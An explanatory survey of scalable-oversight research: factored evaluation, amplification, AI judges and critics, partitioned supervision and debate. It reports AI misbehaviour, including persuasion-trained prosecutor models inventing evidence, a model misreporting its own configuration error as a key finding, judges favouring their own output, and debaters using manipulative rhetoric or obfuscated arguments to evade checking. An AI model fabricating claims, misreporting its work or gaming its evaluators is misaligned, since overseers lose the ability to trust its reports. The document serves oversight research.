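In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues made the judge's belief the explicit goal of training. A small language model acted as prosecutor in cases drawn from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved a juror towards conviction over three rounds.

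Both the juror and the auditor that looked for dishonest tactics were AI models. After 100 training steps, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models shifted an initially sceptical juror's belief by an average of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.49 before training. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also invented more claims in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

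The same model, Qwen3.5-35B, served as both juror and auditor. As auditor, it flagged invented claims in arguments that had persuaded it as juror. This suggests that a judge who misses a falsehood while forming an overall opinion may still catch it when asked to check each claim against the evidence.

The prosecutors' false claims weren't always knowing lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutors whether their invented claims were true, the prosecutors often answered yes, and further training made them worse at identifying the inventions. Teaching them to identify invented claims almost perfectly hardly changed how many dishonest tactics they used. Telling them which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.

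Penalising dishonest tactics worked better. With instructions about acceptable tactics and a penalty for each type of dishonest tactic, 200 training steps cut the number of dishonest tactics per trial by more than half. But persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, compared with about three quarters or more when persuasion was the only goal. The auditor that set the penalties also counted the remaining tactics, so part of the reduction may come from tactics it missed. Having people read a sample of the post-training transcripts would help show how large that part is.

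## Splitting a hard comparison into questions people can answer

The AI juror in the Old Bailey trials accepted invented evidence when forming an overall opinion, but flagged it when checking each claim separately. Factored evaluation applies the same idea to comparisons. A judge who can't tell which of two solutions is better asks simpler questions about them, and keeps splitting those questions until someone can answer them directly.

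### Whether to have laser eye surgery

Andreas Stuhlmüller explained the method with a medical example in a 2019 talk, which Ought published as *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. Ought, a nonprofit, studied how to get good answers to open-ended questions from experts one can't fully trust, whether people or AI systems.

Someone who wears glasses is considering laser eye surgery and asks two experts. One advises against it because of the risk of complications. The other recommends it because over ten years it would pay for itself in money and time. The experts care only about the score they get, and the person doesn't know enough to choose between them. But the person can answer easier questions that bear on the choice:

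| Question | Competing answers | How a judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Should I have the surgery? | "No, the risks outweigh the benefits" or "Yes, it pays for itself" | Ask which factors matter, how surgery and glasses compare on them, and what follows |
| Which factors matter? | "Appearance, effectiveness…" or "Fraud, mutations…" | Ask which factors the most relevant Reddit posts and the latest clinical trial mention |
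| Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | "Appearance, cost, risk of complications" or "Fraud, cancer risk" | Read the posts |

Judges then work from the bottom of the table up. The first reads the posts and picks the list that matches them. The judge of the middle question uses that list, and a similar one from the clinical trial, to decide which factors matter. That answer, along with the comparison of surgery and glasses on each factor, helps settle the top question. At every level, the expert whose answer wins gets the reward. If the experts are AI models, the two answers can be samples from the same model, and the verdict is used to train it in the same way as an ordinary human comparison.

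The bottom question is easy partly because it is about what the posts mention, not whether they are right. If ten posts exaggerate a danger, a correct answer to that question will carry the exaggeration into the answers higher in the table, unless it is caught while answering another question. The final step also depends on how much the person minds wearing glasses, which can't be looked up on a web page.

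The experts can help the judge come up with questions. In Ought's scheme, a judge can ask them for the best argument that one answer is better, and then ask how strong that argument is. With Plans A and B, an expert rewarded for defending Plan B has a good reason to bring up the file name. An outsider can then check whether it is visible to the model.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

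Ought originally had people split up the task itself. For example, someone asked to list all the nouns in a sentence would give parts of the job to others and combine their results. In March 2019, Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, people don't need to rebuild that ability out of small steps. Training also requires a judgment of which answer is better, which a comparison provides.

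Iterated amplification trains a model on answers that a person produces with the model's help. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe a person who answers a question by putting several subquestions to copies of the model and using the replies. The model learns to predict this team's answers. At first its replies are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can handle those questions, the team can answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification, because the model imitates the team. Ought points out that using the team's verdicts as rewards instead is effectively factored evaluation.

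Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether people can split real tasks.

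Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind in 2018, works like RLHF except that AI assistants help the judge. Developers first train the assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided, such as summarising a chapter or finding a contradiction in a plot. The judge then uses them to compare solutions to a harder task, such as writing a novel. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which they use to train a policy for the harder task. That policy can later help judge a task that is harder still. An assistant that has learned to hide its mistakes from people would therefore mislead the judges at the next level too.

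*Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), by Jeff Wu and colleagues, was an early large application of this approach. Their model summarised passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, so people could judge one step without reading the whole book. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites it as a method for tasks that are easy to split, which research plans may not be.

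### Testing the method on reviews

AI models in 2019 couldn't do this kind of reasoning well, so Ought used people as both judges and experts. A judge had to choose between two answers about a music review while reading at most 650 characters. One expert was honest and the other was trying to pass off a wrong answer, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who chose between two new answers. One set of questions ran for more than two months and grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people without reaching a verdict. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

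Ought therefore tried something more limited, and published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree to support it, with a few subclaims under the main claim and quotations under each. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

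Participants judged one step at a time without seeing the rest of the tree. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and up to 200 against it, taken from reviews of up to about 5,000 characters. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

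People who saw only the main claims guessed correctly on 20 of 51, so they couldn't tell true from false without the evidence. With the trees, the results depended heavily on how Ought combined people's estimates. These are the results for 24 true and 25 false claims:

| A step passes if… | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone puts it above 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |
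| About three quarters put it above 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 59% |
| At least half put it above 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 55% |

The first row looks encouraging, but Ought chose that rule because it worked well on these same claims. Under the other two rules, the judges did little better than someone who rejected everything, who would be right 51% of the time. (In the second row, the published rates imply eight wrongly accepted claims, though the text counts nine.)

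Judges did catch some bad arguments. In nine of the trees for false claims, at least about a quarter of the judges gave some step less than a 25% chance of being right. This happened in only one tree for a true claim.

The arguments they missed show why a small piece of a text can mislead. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers well. The reviewer was describing immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could show it. The claim was more than 60% likely given the quotations alone and less than 10% likely given the whole review.

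In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined. They also tended to believe whatever they read, and most steps got an average estimate above 50% even when the claim was false.

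Ought's staff wrote the claims and the trees, knowing what the experiment was for. More splitting also didn't clearly help, which is a further problem for the theory. With simpler trees, which put quotations directly under the main claim, 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones passed under the rule that worked best for those trees. The difference from the larger trees' results could easily be due to chance.

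### How errors build up

Splitting a question creates more places to make a mistake. If a verdict depends on ten subjudgements, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The verdict may still be correct if the mistakes are on minor points, but the judge can't count on that.

If three people answer each question, their errors are independent and the majority decides, each subjudgement is right 99.3% of the time, and all ten are right about 93% of the time. But majority votes backfire on deceptive questions, like the pairs of plans that each judge got right only 40% of the time. If one of the ten questions is like that, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is much lower:

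| People per question | Ten ordinary questions | Nine ordinary, one deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 93% | 33% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 15% |

Asking three people instead of one helps despite the deceptive question, because the extra votes correct mistakes on the other nine. With 25 people, almost no mistakes remain on those nine, so the extra votes mostly do harm.

Requiring every step to pass also shifts errors toward rejecting true claims and away from accepting false ones. If judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, a true claim with ten sound steps fails about 40% of the time. If they also miss 5% of bad steps, a ten-step claim with one bad step passes only about 3% of the time, because the judges have to miss that step and pass the other nine. This may be worthwhile where accepting false claims is the main danger, and Ought says it cares most about avoiding that, but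 it also means rejecting a lot of good work.

All these figures assume that judges are 95% accurate on the questions that decide the comparison. An expert who wants a wrong answer to win will put the mistake where judges are most likely to miss it, or hide it in an argument so large that nobody can find it (the problem of obfuscated arguments). The ten answers may also rest on the same source, in which case one error in that source can make several of them wrong.

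Ought found a way to cut the number of judgements, in which the two experts agree on a single path through the questions and accept each other's answers everywhere else. If that path has three questions, all three verdicts are right about 86% of the time. But the method works only if the honest expert knows where the other expert's answer is weakest.

### Problems that may not split

John Wentworth, who doubts that checking is generally easier than doing, also doubts that people can split up hard problems well. Wentworth accepts that some work divides neatly, as on a production line. But alignment research contains many subproblems, and the method could fail if people can't split even one of them without missing something crucial. Companies have strong reasons to divide intellectual work efficiently, but in Wentworth's experience they are bad at it. For example, a business owner and a lawyer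 will usually draft a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law.

Someone who had worked on hardware teams replied with a similar example. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, so whoever worked on the laser also had to understand the algorithm. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explained things to one another.

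Wentworth also points to a 2018 experiment in which programmers took ten-minute turns at maths and coding puzzles, using the notes and code earlier players had left. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people. The players had little practice and many chains were short, so this is weak evidence that the puzzles couldn't be split. One player reported making the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

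Wentworth's critics reply that copies of an AI model would differ from a company's employees. The copies could share a goal, so they would have less reason to compete for credit. Developers could design a detailed procedure once and have every copy follow it, whereas a company has to train each new employee. The system could also be enormous, since 100 rounds of amplification would approximate an organisation with about 2¹⁰⁰ members if each copy can ask two subquestions.

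Wentworth answers that even start-ups of about 20 people who broadly share a goal have trouble coordinating, and that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. People in a very large tree might also pass the most persuasive messages upward, whether or not they are true, even if everyone means well. The critics' point about procedures seems stronger than their point about size, but someone still has to invent the procedures. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but concluded that a few people would have to work full time on developing them.

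Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. In amplification, people split questions only to produce training examples, and the trained model can reach the answers by its own method. This helps with efficiency, but if their answers miss something because of how they split the question, the model will learn to miss it too.

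Comparing two solutions should be easier to split into parts than producing one, because a single decisive difference can settle the comparison. But that difference may not be visible in any one part. Suppose one person checks the file names in Plan A and another checks what the model is allowed to read. The first approves scheming_test.py because it is a sensible name for a test, and the second approves letting the model read the project folder because that is normal. Neither notices that the model can read the file's name. A third person has to consider the two facts together to catch the problem.

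### Asking specialists what the answer is not

Partitioned supervision uses narrow expertise without splitting the problem. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, each from a different branch of medicine, and no doctor knows enough to say which. A heart specialist may still be able to rule out the heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such answers.

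For each question, chance picks one of the K options, and the specialist responsible for it says whether it is correct. A "yes" reveals the answer, while a "no" rules out one option. Let q be the share of "no" questions on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The estimate of the AI's accuracy is then

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The AI never picks the ruled-out option when it is right, and has a 1 in K − 1 chance of picking it when it is wrong, because the choice of specialist was random. With four options, an AI that is right 70% of the time picks the ruled-out option on a third of its mistakes, or 10% of all questions. So q is 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

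A "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) "no" answers, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested this on benchmarks with known answers. The estimates below are averages over three runs, with the typical standard error of one run in brackets. The combined estimate uses the correct answers and K − 1 times as many ruled-out options:

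| Benchmark | Correct answers only | Same number of ruled-out options | Combined | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) | 78.0% |
| MedQA (4 options) | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) | 92.7% |
| GPQA (4 options) | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) | 59.5% |
| MATH (5 options) | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) | 44.2% |

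The formula works as it should, and combining both kinds of label reduces the random error. But no specialists took part. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from the answer key, so they were all correct. If real specialists wrongly ruled out their own disease 10% of the time it was present, a perfect AI would appear only about 90% accurate.

Yin and colleagues also used the "no" answers to improve AI systems. Two programs, ADAS and AFlow, searched for better ways to organise a language model's work and kept the designs that did best on the "no" answers. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on all three benchmarks tested. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% when it used q as its score and 42.4% when it used the corrected estimate. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to extra noise in the corrected estimate, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the correction only rescales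 q. On the same labels, both scores rank designs in the same order, so the gap must come from luck or from how the search program uses the size of the scores.

The method doesn't directly help people choose between two experiment plans, because ruling out one plan already picks the other. A lab could instead use it to test an AI system that diagnoses failed experiments, with statisticians, programmers and other specialists each ruling out causes in their own field. Yin and colleagues suggest something similar for software bugs, where engineers confirm that the fault isn't in their component. The method requires a list with exactly one correct cause, but an experiment can fail for two reasons at once or for a reason nobody listed.

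## Using AI verdicts and critiques to help the judge

An AI model could help an outsider compare the two experiment plans by giving a verdict, such as that Plan B is better. It could also give a critique, which points out flaws, such as that the tested model can read the file name scheming_test.py. The outsider has to take the verdict on trust, but can check the critique by opening the project folder and seeing what the tested model can access.

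Checking a named flaw is usually easier than finding it, which takes a search. If Plan A has 300 details that could each spoil the experiment, and each takes a minute to consider, a full search takes five hours. Someone who knows which detail to look at needs one minute. If the critic names 30 flaws and only one is real, the judge may need half an hour, which is still ten times faster than searching. The advantage disappears if the judge can find the detail but can't understand why it matters.

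### Testing an AI judge for bias

Verdicts take less work to use than critiques because nobody has to check anything, and AI models are now more accurate than people on many tasks. But AI judges also respond to factors unrelated to quality, and a lab can test for the best-known of these.

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever solution comes first, or whichever comes second. The AI judges that Jha tested often reversed their verdicts when the order changed, but a judge that is merely undecided will too. To tell bias from indecision, a lab can run every pair in both orders and count which position won when the verdicts conflict. Suppose they conflict on 300 of 1,000 pairs. If the judge picked whichever solution came first in about 150 of these and whichever came second in the rest, it is probably guessing on close pairs. A split of 250 to 50 would mean it favours the first position.

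The lab should run the two orders in separate conversations, because Wu found that some AI judges go along with whatever they are told they chose before. It can then record the conflicting pairs as ties or pass them to a person. The other 700 verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that favors Plan A for its size will favor it in either order.

To test for length bias, the lab can pad a solution by restating its points and measure how often the padding changes the verdict. Counting how often the longer solution wins isn't enough, because longer solutions may really be better. The lab can also use pairs where the better solution is already known. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs where the better solution is longer, and on 60% of pairs where it is shorter, favours length. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the judge's overall accuracy is 75%, which doesn't reveal this bias,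 and a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to write longer solutions.

### Judges that prefer their own work

AI judges also tend to favour their own output, a bias called self-preference. Waiting for better models may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

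A model that usually picks its own solution may usually be right, so testing whether it favours itself requires pairs where the better solution is known. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs in which its own solution is better and 100 in which someone else's is. If it gets 10 of the first group wrong and 40 of the second, it may favour itself, or the second group may be harder. If a judge from another developer makes about as many mistakes in one group as in the other on the same pairs, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

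In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, described by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, judged all 135 resulting papers. It found only 21 free of integrity violations, such as describing work that the system hadn't done. Eleven of those 21 were its own, and six were by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have favored OpenAI's models, or its own papers may really have been the most honest. Scientists who checked its verdicts on scientific quality agreed with only about two thirds of them, so it would be worth having another company's model judge the same papers.

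Using a different company's model as the judge doesn't remove a general preference for AI writing, if there is one. Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, while former journal editors did so in 87% of the pairs they saw, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three editors each judged ten pairs, so 87% is probably 26 verdicts out of 30. The AI reviews do seem better on the whole, but a judge that always gives the same verdict can't help anyone find the cases where the human reviewer did better.

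A panel of models from several developers helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap so much, as Kohli found.

### Early work on critiques

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques in 2022. People who saw these critiques next to a summary found about 50% more flaws than people without them, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recount in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). But Saunders's team also found that a model's ability to explain flaws could lag behind its ability to detect them, so it might correctly label an answer as flawed but fail to write a critique that showed a person what was wrong. The best argument for using verdicts is therefore that they can contain information the critiques leave out.

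In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that a model had written, so the researchers knew what the critic should find. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it reported fewer of these than CriticGPT did alone, presumably because they checked some of its claims and dropped the false ones.

When most solutions are sound, the flaws an AI critic invents can outnumber the real ones it finds. Suppose 10% of solutions have a serious flaw, and the critic reports one in 90% of the flawed solutions and 30% of the sound ones. It reports a flaw in 36% of all solutions, and three quarters of those reports are false alarms. A judge who believes every critique will reject 30% of the sound solutions. A lab should therefore include sound solutions when it tests a critic, and count how many false alarms its judges catch.

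When comparing two solutions, the critic has to look equally hard for flaws in both. If it lists six small problems with Plan B and doesn't examine Plan A, an outsider will probably choose Plan A. The lab can ask the critic for the most serious flaw in each plan and let the judge weigh the two.

The critic also needs to see more than the written report. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye, describes an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who saw only the write-up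 might believe the finding, although the mistake could be confirmed in minutes from the settings and logs. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports a similar result from a study of 936 AI agents doing research, in which reviews based on text alone missed flaws that showed up when reviewers ran the code and data.

### Checking whether the critic found the real flaw

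When a critic helps judges reject a flawed solution, it may have found the real flaw or invented one that happened to lead to the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws to tell these cases apart. It contains long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones.

The errors came from several sources. The medical part uses 319 exam questions. GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly, so these errors are the model's own. Two clinicians reviewed each answer and its reasoning, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For 191 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts, most with PhDs, rewrote them where possible to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert even after an internet search. For the programming part, GPT-4 put bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept only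 programs that failed the official tests and whose bugs GPT-4 then missed. They also collected arguments for and against each program, and programmers marked the flaws in those arguments. In law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, experts marked every sentence of a set of AI-written arguments.

In the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues gave eight models two jobs, to say whether a solution was correct and to identify the error if it wasn't. They scored the first job with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares, the share of accepted solutions that are correct and the share of correct solutions accepted. A judge who accepts everything can still get a fairly high F1, so the table includes that score for comparison:

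| | F1, accepting everything | F1, best model | F1, experts | Errors identified, best model | Errors identified, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science solutions | 0.67 | 0.80 | – | 69% | 79% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Mathematics and related problems | 0.67 | 0.87 | – | 87% | 91% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about programs | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
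| Sentences about Lojban | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The newest models in this test, o3 and Claude Opus 4, are from 2025, so current models would probably score higher. Even so, the best model was at least close to the experts in every row with human results.

AI's large apparent lead in the medical row depends on questionable ground truth. The clinicians who wrote the notes agreed with the official exam answers on only 51% to 59% of the questions. Recchia and colleagues kept a question if at least one of its two clinicians agreed with the official answer, which left 222 of the 319. The human score also comes from a single clinician, and a group would probably have done better.

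In the science row, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. A lab that picked its critic by the accuracy of its verdicts could therefore end up with one that explains flaws badly. When o3 could see the correct solution, it identified 79% of the errors, ten percentage points more than the best model did without seeing it. So models overlook some errors that they are able to recognise. Some of the remaining 21% may be ambiguous, since experts can disagree about which step is the first wrong one.

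The hardest test used arguments with the right conclusion about whether a program was buggy but bad reasons for it. The best model identified the flaw in the reasons only 40% of the time, and human experts only 26%. This is worrying for critiques, because a judge who knows that a program fails may accept any plausible explanation of why. But the low human score also suggests that the experts' notes often disagreed, which would lower everyone's score.

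An AI model also did the grading here. A version of Claude decided whether each error a model described matched the one in the expert's notes, and some of the models it graded were Claude models. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured certain styles of explanation. The errors came from GPT-4 and human experts, so they may also be unlike those a deceptive model would leave.

### Combining people with a stronger model

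An AI model that is better than people overall will still get some questions wrong that people get right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether a human-AI team could take advantage of this. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual searches, long stories and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, at least three per question, and GPT-5-mini answered each one 20 times. The researchers left out one source, on which the model was right 98.3% of the time. On 952 test questions from the other eight sources, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%.

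The simplest way to combine the model's answers with the people's was to use the people's when the model's confidence was low and the model's otherwise. The best version of this rule got 69.3% right, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. A test at the usual threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether the gain is real.

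A larger gain was possible. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between their answers when they disagreed would have scored about 78%. But the model's confidence was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and on the deception questions it did not help tell them apart.

People's errors also overlapped with the model's. If the errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on half of the questions that the model missed, but they were right on only 29%, which implies a correlation of about 0.29. By Kohli's formula, the people's majority vote and the model's vote together are worth about 1.6 independent votes. Some of the overlap must come from sources that are hard for everyone, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which people scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%.

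Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. The test set had 122 of these. In one method, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. By majority vote, people answered 43 questions correctly without the suggestions and 47 with them, while the model alone got 46.

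Xu and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to overreliance, noting that people tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was correct. This seems right, although the suggestions didn't make people less accurate overall where the model was wrong. But a lab could have got nearly the same result by using the model's answers without paying human judges.

The other method split each question into about nine parts. People answered the parts on which the model was unsure, and the model combined the answers into a final one. This helped with factual searches and long stories, where the parts were fairly independent, but the method got every deception question wrong. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues write that both methods improved people's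 accuracy on these 122 questions, but in their own figures the majority's accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.5% with splitting.

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants saw the correct answer after every question and trailed their model by less on one of the two tests. Xu and colleagues' participants were also laypeople, and experts might catch more of the model's mistakes. People seem to have most to add on the deception questions. In one set, people tended to notice manipulation while the model noticed technical threats. But their overall scores on that set, 83.3% and 81.7%, differ by one question out of 60.

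### Choosing what the judge sees

A lab should take the AI's verdict when the AI is clearly more accurate than the lab's judges on the same kind of pair, even after the judges have had help, and the judges can't tell when the AI is wrong. If the judges could overrule it, they would mostly replace right verdicts with wrong ones. But the AI shouldn't judge its own solutions. The lab also has to keep testing the AI on pairs with known answers during training, because the policy will learn to produce whatever the AI wrongly rewards.

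Showing only the critique is better when the judge can confirm the flaw in the time available, as with the file name in Plan A. The critic should leave out which plan it prefers, since a judge who knows its preference may not check the flaw. Some flaws the critic names have a good answer that the judge won't think of, so some debate protocols let the solution's author reply.

Sometimes the judge should choose a solution before seeing the AI's verdict or critique. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of pairs, a judge is right on 65%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 59% of pairs and disagree on 41%. If an expert reviews only the disagreements and settles each one correctly, the final verdict is right on 93% of pairs. If the judge sees the AI's verdict first and copies it, no disagreements reach the expert, and accuracy stays at 80%.

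This works less well when the AI and the outsider make the same errors. If both favor large experiments, they will agree on Plan A, and the expert will never see the pair. The lab should therefore also send the expert a random sample of the pairs on which they agree.

Recording the judge's choice before they see the critique also makes it possible to measure how critiques affect accuracy. If judges compare 200 pairs with known answers, and after reading the critiques change 30 verdicts from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, their accuracy rises by ten percentage points. The 10 cases that became wrong are worth reading individually, because they show which invented or exaggerated flaws the judges believed.

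## Having AI systems debate before the judge

A judge who reads only a critique may reject a good solution over an objection that its author could have answered. In a debate, the judge hears both sides. Two AI systems argue for different solutions, and training rewards the system the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI on questions that people can't judge without help.

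Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. The trained model could then answer questions without holding a debate.

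### How one line of argument can settle a large question

Suppose one debater defends Plan A and the other defends Plan B. Plan A's defender points to the plan's 500 test situations. Plan B's defender replies that the tested model can see a file called scheming_test.py. Plan A's defender says the model has no access to the folder containing that file, and Plan B's defender produces a log in which the model lists the folder's contents. The judge only has to read the log to settle the question of access.

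A debate covers only some of the strengths and weaknesses of the two plans. If each turn allows ten possible replies, there are a million possible six-turn debates, and the judge sees only one. That can be enough if both debaters always choose their strongest reply. A debater who changes the subject concedes the point. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other replies that Bali is warmer. The first can answer that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but should lose for switching to Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

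Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose a debater called Alice says there are 19. Alice then has to give a count for each half of the range, and the opponent, Bob, picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
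| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49 to 56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 to 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 (49 = 7 × 7) |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 49 isn't prime. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this for PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such question, a fast judge can reach the right answer by judging a perfectly played debate. A fast judge who only checks evidence from one side is limited to questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

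But perfect play can require an impossible amount of computing. Alice has to know the exact number of primes in each range, and Bob has to know which count is wrong. Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy and base their hopes for debate in practice on a separate claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments are the only way to find out whether this is true in a given setting.

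Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, and the researchers stress that debate needs evidence that can't be faked. The log in the debate about Plan A, for example, would be useless if a debater could edit it.

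### The judge still has to choose between two arguments

Debate replaces a comparison of two plans with a comparison of two arguments, which may be just as hard. It helps only if it reaches a claim the judge can assess correctly. Suppose Plan A's defender says the log shows the model never opened the test file. This is true but irrelevant, because the model could read the file's name without opening it. The opponent can explain this, but a judge who doesn't know how such a model reads a folder will have two confident explanations and no way to choose between them.

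If judges share a systematic error about that last claim, training will teach debaters to steer towards it. The way debaters speak can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Manipulative rhetoric moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

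### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters at first got away with being vague, so the researchers changed the rules. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater ask a saved copy of the opponent what an earlier statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since that statement, so it can't pick whichever meaning has become convenient.

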